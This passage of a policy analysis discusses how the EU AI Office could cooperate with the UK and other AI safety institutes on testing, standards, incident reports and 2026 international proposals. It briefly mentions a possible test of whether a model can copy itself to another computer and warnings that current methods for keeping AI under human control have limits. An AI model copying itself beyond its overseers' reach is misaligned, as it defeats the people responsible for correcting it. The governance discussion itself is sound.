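The British and American governments signed a memorandum for their institutes in April 2024, shortly before the TTC met in Leuven. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes much more specific plans than the EU and the US set out that month.

| | UK and US institutes | AI Office and US institute |
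| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Memorandum signed by two ministers | Commitment in a joint statement |
| Testing | At least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | No joint test planned |
| Staff | Exchanges to be explored | No exchanges planned |
| Information | Capabilities and risks of models, and technical safety research | Benchmarks, potential risks and future trends |
| Known bilateral work by the end of 2024 | Joint tests of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Talks on watermarking, computing and weather modelling |

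A Commission spokesperson told Science|Business that the EU welcomed cooperation among democracies and would use a meeting in Leuven to set out the AI Office's own cooperation with the US institute. After the meeting, Science|Business reported that the AI Office and the US institute would work together on tools for evaluating models, which made the two arrangements sound more alike than they turned out to be.

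Different standards explain little of the gap. In April 2024 no European standard for the AI Act existed, and the British and American institutes had no common standard either. They signed the memorandum partly to develop a common approach. The UK institute was also well funded, and the AI Office was only weeks old.

The AI Office's inability to conclude agreements itself also explains little. Ministers signed for the British and American institutes, and the Commission could sign for the AI Office if it decided that such an agreement was worth the political effort.

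#### The 2025 reset and what followed

Relations between the EU and the UK improved after the Labour Party came to power in July 2024. At a summit on 19 May 2025, the two sides agreed on a new strategic partnership, made up of a security and defence partnership and a "Common Understanding" on other areas of cooperation.

AI was not a priority in the Common Understanding between the UK and the EU. The British government's description of the agreement, in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *UK-EU relations a decade on* (2026), covers food and farm trade, emissions trading, law enforcement and migration, energy, and mobility for students and young people. The committee complained of "an underwhelming amount of progress" after thirteen months. The government replied that it had, among other things, agreed to rejoin the EU's Erasmus+ exchange programme and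 held its first ministerial dialogue with the EU on foreign and security policy.

The security talks came closer to the UK institute's field. They included consultations on hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation. SC Media UK's *What UK-EU cyber cooperation talks mean for cybersecurity* covers further talks on cyber cooperation. The two sides could use these channels to pass on a warning about an AI-assisted attack, but the channels would be less useful for agreeing on how to test a model before anyone uses it in such an attack.

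In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then the British business secretary, suggested a technology deal with the EU like the one Britain had signed with the US. He told a conference in Brussels that the US deal had taken three months (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*).

The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 between the UK and the US is a doubtful model for cooperation on safety. It rests on an informal memorandum that covers nuclear energy, quantum technology and exports of data centres, as well as AI research and standards. Kirkwood describes how it stalled almost immediately over American farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks had restarted by February 2026, but the disputes over tax and online safety were still unresolved in October. A narrow memorandum between the AI Office and the UK institute would offer businesses less but would also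 give negotiators fewer reasons to hold it up.

At the second summit, in Brussels on 20 November 2026, the leaders agreed to launch a digital partnership in 2027 that could cover AI safety, digital wallets, quantum computing and other subjects. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that they had not yet settled its structure or function. They wanted to work together on technology "while safeguarding our regulatory autonomy", which suggests that neither side expects the UK to adopt the AI Act or the EU to accept British tests automatically.

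AI safety was still a minor part of the summit. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) mentions a series of results under the reset. The Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) lists separate British government explanations of the arrangements on food safety, emissions trading and young people, but none on AI.

Two weeks later, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, signed an agreement that lets the UK take part in the EU's civilian missions abroad. *AB ile İngiltere arasında güvenlik işbirliğini güçlendirecek anlaşma imzalandı* (Valente Rasquinho, 2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the agreement as part of the wider improvement in relations since 2024. Britain and the EU can clearly conclude a formal agreement on security, but they have not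 yet given AI testing the same priority.

#### A partner without an AI law

Britain has no general AI law, and as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain, the UK institute could compel developers to share models only if Parliament passed a law allowing it. In some ways this makes the institute easier to work with, because it has no official British thresholds or penalties to defend and can discuss a test with the AI Office as a purely scientific matter.

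The AI Office has no British counterpart with similar regulatory duties. If it finds that a model is unsafe, no British authority can order the developer to make the same correction. This also makes it harder to exchange confidential information, because the AI Act allows such exchanges with foreign "regulatory authorities". A British law giving the UK institute formal powers might solve the legal problem, but could make developers more guarded with the institute.

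Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. They propose that it act as an honest broker in technical research, since it belongs to neither AI superpower, and that it develop Inspect, its free software for evaluating models. Several other national institutes already use Inspect. Shared software can make testers' methods more alike without a treaty or a standards committee, because everyone who keeps the default settings runs the same test in the same way. The AI Office could adopt Inspect without asking the British government.

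#### What the UK has signed with others

The UK made or renewed three arrangements with other countries in 2026.

| Date | Partner | Type | Relevant content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 May | Australia | Memorandum | Information on advanced AI, evaluation practices, research findings |
| 13 October | Canada | Renewed partnership | Technical standards, sensitive reporting, staff exchanges, coordinated evaluations |
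| 12 November | Norway | Statement of intent | Computing, defence, AI security, international governance |

The UK's memorandum with Australia weakens the idea that the AI Office was simply too new for a formal arrangement in 2024. Governments that see a shared danger can evidently sign an agreement before they have finished recruiting. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* announced the agreement and warned about how quickly AI's hacking abilities were improving.

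The UK's partnership with Canada is the most relevant to standards. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments put standards first among their priorities and plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The EU is not a member and has no equivalent channel with all five countries.

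Norway is outside the Five Eyes and has close legal ties to the EU. As an EEA member, it also has a say in the final decision on the standards for the AI Act. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still includes AI security. The statement is much less specific than the Canadian partnership, but it shows that the British government is willing to make AI agreements with countries closely tied to EU regulation.

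### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

The EU cooperates on AI with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada through digital partnerships, as Blablová and colleagues note. It launched the first two in 2022 and the others in 2023. They are political arrangements that cover many digital subjects, so they give officials a regular reason to meet but do not oblige the AI Office to carry out joint testing. The partnership planned with Britain for 2027 would give the UK roughly the same kind of formal arrangement.

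The four countries' institutes are also founding members of the international network, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement. Most of their known technical contact with the AI Office has been through the network's joint exercises, which involve many members. The AI Office has no public memorandum with any of the four institutes. That may not matter much for Japan and Singapore, because their institutes already meet the Office in the network and their governments have another channel for anything that needs political approval. A separate memorandum would be more useful if the institutes wanted to exchange staff or share information about a particular company.

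#### South Korea, the other partner with a general AI law

South Korea is an especially interesting partner because its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in several ways. It requires companies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending, and to tell people when they are using generative AI. Developers of the largest models have extra safety duties. The Korean law also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis.

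The two laws still differ considerably. South Korea's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to South Korea's safety duties. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

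Even so, a common legal approach should make some kinds of cooperation easier. The Korean science ministry enforces the Basic Act, so it fits the AI Act's term "regulatory authority" better than the UK or US institute does. The Commission could more confidently make a confidentiality arrangement with the ministry, and the two could then exchange information about, for example, a model that had caused accidents in both the EU and South Korea. The Korean institute is a research body, so the arrangement would probably have to cover what the ministry may pass on to it. No such arrangement is public.

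Standards could help here too. A company that sells a hiring tool in Seoul and Paris has to manage the tool's risks under both laws. If Europe and South Korea measured errors the same way, the company could run one set of tests and send the results to both authorities, even if each accepted a different error rate. The two sides can work on such methods in SC 42, the international committee for AI standards, where South Korea has a vote.

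The public record suggests that technical capacity and willingness to take part have mattered more than similar laws in the AI Office's cooperation with other institutes. South Korea has rules similar to the EU's, but it does not appear to be the Office's closest partner. The Office has run cybersecurity tests with Britain and Australia, neither of which has a comparable law, while South Korea's institute helped to analyse the results. This evidence is limited because the Korean law is less than a year old and the joint tests took place before it applied.

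### How far standards explain the pattern

Standards are unlikely to be the main cause of the weaker relationship with the US, because the bilateral dialogue, active in 2024, had apparently lapsed long before the Commission cited its first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026. Between those dates, a new American administration took office, gave the US institute a mandate to resist foreign regulation, and threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. Politics and trade explain the weaker relationship much better than any technical difference over how to test a model.

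The UK institute has signed texts with Australia and Canada but has no public one with the AI Office. This is almost the opposite of what one would expect if standards explained cooperation between institutes. The British standards body is a full member of CEN and CENELEC and adopts European standards, and no country with a non-European institute has comparable access.

Security ties better explain the deeper British arrangements. The US, Canada and Australia all belong to the Five Eyes, and governments that already exchange intelligence have secure channels and vetted staff for discussing dangerous models. These ties matter less for ordinary scientific cooperation, as the work of the AI Office and the UK institute in the network shows. They also don't explain why Britain and the EU have agreed on civilian missions but not on AI.

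Access to companies is probably an important reason for British caution, though the evidence is indirect and no British official is known to have said so. The UK institute depends on the cooperation of American developers, which the White House has shown it can interrupt. A public agreement with the regulator that is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic could annoy both the companies and the administration while Britain is negotiating with Washington over taxes and tariffs. The September episode could also make Britain more willing to reach an agreement, since a partner that can legally demand a model after its release is more attractive if voluntary access is unreliable.

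Staffing probably affects how much the AI Office can do with any partner. The few dozen people who work on safety have also been responsible for enforcement since August 2026. A network meeting lets them deal with nine other members at once, whereas nine bilateral programmes would each need meetings, secure systems and report writers. Britain's agreement with an institute that did not yet fully exist suggests that a shortage of staff need not stop the AI Office from signing agreements. The shortage is more likely to limit the work done under them.

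Standards limit what the AI Office can put into such an agreement. Britain and Canada can aim for standards that help them recognise each other's security practices, but the Commission cannot promise that a British method will give companies a presumption of conformity. It could still offer to compare methods, exchange staff or take part in joint tests without changing any standard, so it is hard to blame CEN and CENELEC for the lack of a public agreement even on those points.

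## Proposals for making the cooperation formal

In March 2025 Thurnherr and colleagues published 58 ideas for how the AI Office and the UK institute could share or divide their work. Few would need a new law, but neither body is known to have adopted them as a plan. In autumn 2026 governments proposed much bigger steps, including a board to test AI models before release and an international institution to set standards.

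### Four levels of engagement

When the brief came out, the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. Both bodies were still young and flexible, which Thurnherr and colleagues saw as an opportunity to build links between them. They described four levels of engagement:

- Collaboration means that people from both bodies work on the same problem together. It suits urgent problems that neither can solve alone and that involve little sensitive information.
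- Coordination means that each body adapts its work to the other's, so that their results fit together and they avoid doing things twice.
- Communication means that they keep each other informed, and neither expects the other to change its plans.
- Separation means that each acts alone because the information is too sensitive, their priorities differ or joint work would cost too much.

Thurnherr and colleagues considered 15 activities and suggested one idea at each level for nearly all of them. The table shows six of the activities.

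| Activity | Collaboration | Coordination | Communication | Separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running evaluations | Test released models together | Agree who tests which systems | Share testing tools | Run tests that need sensitive information alone |
| Interpreting results | Recognise each other's results | Meet regularly to discuss them | Share interpretations | Interpret the same results independently if the method is uncertain |
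| Incident reports | Build a common registry | Use compatible definitions | Pass on reports received at home | Monitor highly sensitive incidents alone |
| Risk thresholds | Research how to set them | Measure risk in compatible ways | Share methods | Set thresholds to suit domestic priorities |
| Standards | Harmonise safety standards | Coordinate support for applying them | Share insights from standards work | Explain one's own standards |
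| Research talent | Fund training or exchange staff | Identify shortages together | Share staffing needs | Compete for recruits |

The levels show how closely people would work together, but they don't reliably indicate how difficult a proposal would be to carry out. Passing on incident reports counts only as communication, yet the AI Act's confidentiality rules make it one of the hardest things for the AI Office to do. Developing a new test together would involve much closer work and would break no rule.

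Thurnherr and colleagues allowed for this in part by keeping highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies, at the level of separation. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would probably have been one of these. An exchange that left out such cases would omit much of the information the institutes most want.

### Joint work on standards

Thurnherr and colleagues recommended coordination for much of the work on evaluations, and communication for risk monitoring and incident reports. They recommended the closest level of cooperation for standards and for preparing for international meetings.

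Standards fit the conditions for collaboration well because the finished texts contain few secrets. The two bodies could pool resources and would have more influence together, which seemed important in early 2025 because the US and China were competing over AI. Thurnherr and colleagues wanted to avoid duplicated work because international standards take a long time to develop but might be needed soon. They wrote that a joint effort could increase the influence of bodies including JTC 21.

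This advice is hard to follow within JTC 21. The AI Office cannot draft clauses there or share working drafts with British colleagues, and the institute would have to send its experts through BSI, which has no decisive vote.

The advice works better before the Commission requests a standard. The Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models, the institute's main subject, and it will write that request itself. Scientists from the AI Office and the institute could develop a test of, for example, whether a model can copy itself to another computer. They could run it in both places and specify what any such test must include, and the Commission could then request a standard with those features. CEN and CENELEC could still refuse the request or design the test differently. The AI Office and the institute can therefore collaborate on the science but can do little more than coordinate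 on the standard itself.

The AI Office and the institute would have more freedom with the code of practice. At the code's first review, due by July 2027, the AI Office could invite the institute to contribute as more than an observer.

### Arrangements between the AI Office and an institute

#### A shared library of tests

Sharing tests is the least formal option. An institute can publish a test without a treaty or anyone's permission, as long as the test contains no company secrets. Thurnherr and colleagues suggested sharing evaluation tools and pointed to Inspect, the UK institute's free software.

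A larger plan followed on 9 November 2026. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway agreed to create a public repository that could contain test procedures, benchmarks and results. They also promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. Ten companies signed the declaration too, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

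The declaration is unusually specific about standards. Its signatories want common technical standards that keep pace with the models, as part of a shared framework for evaluating them and managing their risks. They recognise that the international network can help make results comparable. But the AI Office, the UK and the US were not among the first signatories, so the network's best-known testers have not promised to contribute, although the declaration remains open for others to join.

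A useful library would probably need an open part for general methods and a closed part for secret test questions, because developers can train their models on public tests. The closed part would require rules on who may see what, and those are much harder to agree on.

#### Exchanging staff

Thurnherr and colleagues proposed that the two bodies jointly fund researchers who would spend time in both offices, perhaps with other members of the network taking part. This would need contracts and security checks but no change to the AI Act.

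A visitor to the AI Office would have to stay away from open investigations or avoid discussing them with colleagues at home. Work on test methods would avoid most of this problem. The AI Office, which has already lost staff to the UK institute, may also worry about losing more.

#### A memorandum with confidentiality terms

Thurnherr and colleagues saw a memorandum of understanding as a starting point for making the two bodies' evaluation results compatible. It could name contacts, list joint projects and settle who tests which systems first. The UK's memorandum with Australia shows that such an agreement need not be hard to reach.

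The legal process is slightly more demanding for the EU, because the Commission would have to sign for the AI Office and may need approval from the Council, where the member states' governments sit. In 2016, in *Council v Commission* (C-660/13), the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign an addendum to a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it. A memorandum that committed the EU to a policy on AI safety would probably need the Council's approval, though a purely technical arrangement for comparing tests might not.

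Confidentiality terms would be the difficult part, because a non-binding text could hardly guarantee the protection that the AI Act requires, and the UK institute may not qualify to receive confidential information. A first memorandum could exclude such information, or it could include a standard consent form for developers that want both bodies to discuss a particular incident.

#### Recognising each other's evaluations

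The brief lists mutual recognition of evaluation results without specifying its legal form. The bodies could recognise either each other's measurements or the judgements based on them.

Suppose the UK institute finds that a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. If the AI Office recognised the measurement, it would accept the figure of 30 without repeating the test. It could still judge any score above 25 too risky without stronger safeguards, even if the British government accepted 40. If it recognised the verdict, it would have to accept the British conclusion that the model was safe enough.

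The Commission could start to recognise measurements by publishing guidance on when it will normally rely on them. It would need an agreed test method and a way to check that the institute had followed it. Recognising verdicts would require a binding agreement and a change to the AI Act, which gives a foreign safety verdict on a general-purpose model no legal effect. The two sides would also have to agree on thresholds. Neither seems to want this, since both insisted at their November 2026 summit on keeping their "regulatory autonomy".

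### The international plans of 2026

The plans announced in autumn 2026 involve many more governments. Their supporters often use the word "standards" without saying whether they mean technical documents from a standards body or common rules.

#### The September call for testing and oversight

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The first list of signatories included 20 countries and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21.

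The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

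The leaders called on companies to include mandatory testing in their own protocols, but did not ask governments to write it into law. In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk already have to evaluate them. A legal right for the AI Office to run its own tests before release would be new, and would probably require another amendment to the Act.

The institutes would have more to do under this plan, because many countries have no testers of their own. An institution that set standards would also compete with the network, with ISO and IEC, and perhaps with the Commission. Creating such an institution would probably take a treaty. It could not call states together over a capability threshold until they had agreed on that threshold, and the network has not agreed on any.

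At least five of the network's ten members supported the call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Stanciuc noted that the US, the UK, France and Japan had not signed, and neither had China or India. The US was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time, according to the Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the calls from leaders at the UN but argued that the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

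#### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a "technology stability board" with a narrower task, evaluating AI models before companies release them. Evan Solomon, the country's AI minister, put the idea to his G7 counterparts on 22 September, a few days after raising AI safety with other G20 countries. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) also reports that Mark Carney, the prime minister, wanted something like the Financial Stability Board.

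Carney knows that model well because he chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, without a treaty. Its members include finance ministries, central banks, regulators and the European Commission. They promise to apply the common standards it promotes, but it cannot force them to, and it does not inspect banks itself.

A board that tested AI models would therefore differ from the body it is modelled on, which does no such testing. It could hire its own testers, but this would duplicate the institutes' work and require agreements with every major developer. It could instead coordinate testing by the institutes, which would be quicker to start. The AI Office could take part in either arrangement, but before a model's release it would have only the access the developer agreed to give.

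The Canadian Press account does not mention standards, but the board would soon need them, because a developer that got different results from two institutes would ask which result counted.

In December, the plan's backers were still trying to win support for it. According to *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026), Solomon told reporters that Canada wanted something set up very quickly. The idea has some support in Europe. The open letter that Uuk summarised in November asked EU leaders to back it, and the letter's supporters included the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

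#### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when the UK holds the group's presidency in 2027. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The plan had few public details at that point.

Burnham supplied some on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four "guardrails" for governments to agree on:

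- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

This plan gives an AI safety institute the most direct role in standards. The UK institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to work with it on the standards. Thurnherr and colleagues had imagined the roles reversed, with the institute developing new tests and the AI Office turning evaluation methods into standard frameworks.

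In a letter that Burnham asked it to publish, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A standard cannot require a reliable method for controlling a model if nobody has found one, though it can require a developer to test the methods it uses and report the results.

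A G20 compact would have no legal force, and the British proposals would still have to go through the European standards bodies to count under the AI Act. The AI Office could use the proposals sooner to interpret the code of practice. Much of the compact would resemble existing EU arrangements, since the Act already requires incident reports for the most capable models and the code provides for independent evaluators. If the G20 agreed to weaker requirements, duties under EU law would stay the same, but American developers could more easily complain that the EU's rules were stricter than the rest of the world's.

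The G20 works by consensus, so the US, China and Russia would all have to agree. At home, Burnham faces pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Until that law exists, the legal doubts about sending confidential information to the UK institute are likely to remain.

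#### An alliance led by the United States

A different proposal was for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed it at a private lunch with Donald Trump and other G7 leaders in June 2026, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). Canada was in favour, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

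American leadership would remove the biggest obstacle to the other plans. It would also leave the EU in a weak position, because the US institute's mandate is to resist foreign rules that burden American companies. The AI Office might have to explain why it enforced stricter rules than the alliance had agreed on.

### The case for keeping them apart

Thurnherr and colleagues gave three reasons for separation. Every additional person who holds a secret makes a leak more likely. Joint projects take time and money that may be better spent elsewhere. The two bodies also sometimes have different goals. The first reason is hard to dispute for tests of unreleased models, particularly those involving national security, and the second is hard to dispute for an AI Office that is short of staff.

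Institutes can also catch mistakes by working separately. In the network's pilot exercise, three institutes first ran the same maths test with their own software and got different scores. After they found and corrected the problems, Singapore's score rose by more than six percentage points. If all three had used Singapore's original software, they would have agreed on the wrong score. A shared library would help less experienced testers, but institutes that relied on it completely would also share its faults. Institutes can address this by agreeing on what a test should measure and having at least two teams build it independently.

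In November 2026 the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group urged Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI systems "independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them". The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* also recommends international cooperation, so the call for independence is compatible with working with the institutes, but it is a good reason not to depend on them. When the White House interrupted the UK institute's access to new American models in September, an AI Office that relied on British tests would have lost its information too.

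The most common argument for keeping the institutes at a distance from the AI Office is that closer ties could weaken developers' trust, and the public evidence on this is inconclusive. The Paris declaration gives some reason to think the problem is manageable, since OpenAI and Anthropic supported common evaluation standards and a public repository while the Commission was questioning them about safety incidents. But they committed only to publishing non-sensitive findings, and might react differently to an agreement that covered unpublished ones.

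Differences in values matter mainly for setting thresholds. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, while the British government has given its institute a stronger focus on security and the American institute has a mandate to defend national interests. The EU and the two institutes can count successful hacks in the same way without giving up these priorities. But their priorities also affect what they choose to measure, and an institute focused mostly on cyberattacks may never build a test for discrimination.

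Informal work can also be quicker. The network completed its first shared guidance 20 months after its first meeting, about half the time it took the EU to produce its first cited AI standard. Scientists can change a test as soon as a new model makes it too easy, and should not have to ask ministers first. But informal cooperation depends on individuals, who may leave. A short memorandum with a technical annex that the scientists can revise themselves would keep most of the speed and survive a change of staff.

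On balance, the arguments for separation are convincing for investigations, secrets and final decisions about risk, but much weaker for definitions, report formats and test methods. The AI Office could start work on these last three with the UK institute in 2027, under the planned digital partnership, without waiting for the G20.

### How the proposals compare

In the table, "US consent" means the agreement of the American government.

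| Proposal | Legal force | Is US consent necessary? | Does it depend on agreed standards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared library of tests | None | No, except for American government tests | Only on a common format |
| Staff exchange with the UK institute | Contracts with the people involved | No | No |
| Memorandum with the UK institute | Political | No | No, but it could prepare them |
| Confidentiality arrangement with the UK | Would need firm guarantees | No | No |
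| Recognition of measurements | Guidance from the Commission | Only for the US institute's tests | Yes, on test methods |
| Recognition of verdicts | Binding agreement and a change to the AI Act | Only for American verdicts | Yes, including thresholds |
| Technology Stability Board | Probably political, like the Financial Stability Board | Not to create it, but in practice to test unreleased American models | Not at first, but its results would need them |
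| Manchester Compact | Political | Yes | Partly; the UK institute is to propose some |
| International institution from the September call | Probably a treaty | Not to create it, but in practice to verify what American developers do | It would set them itself |
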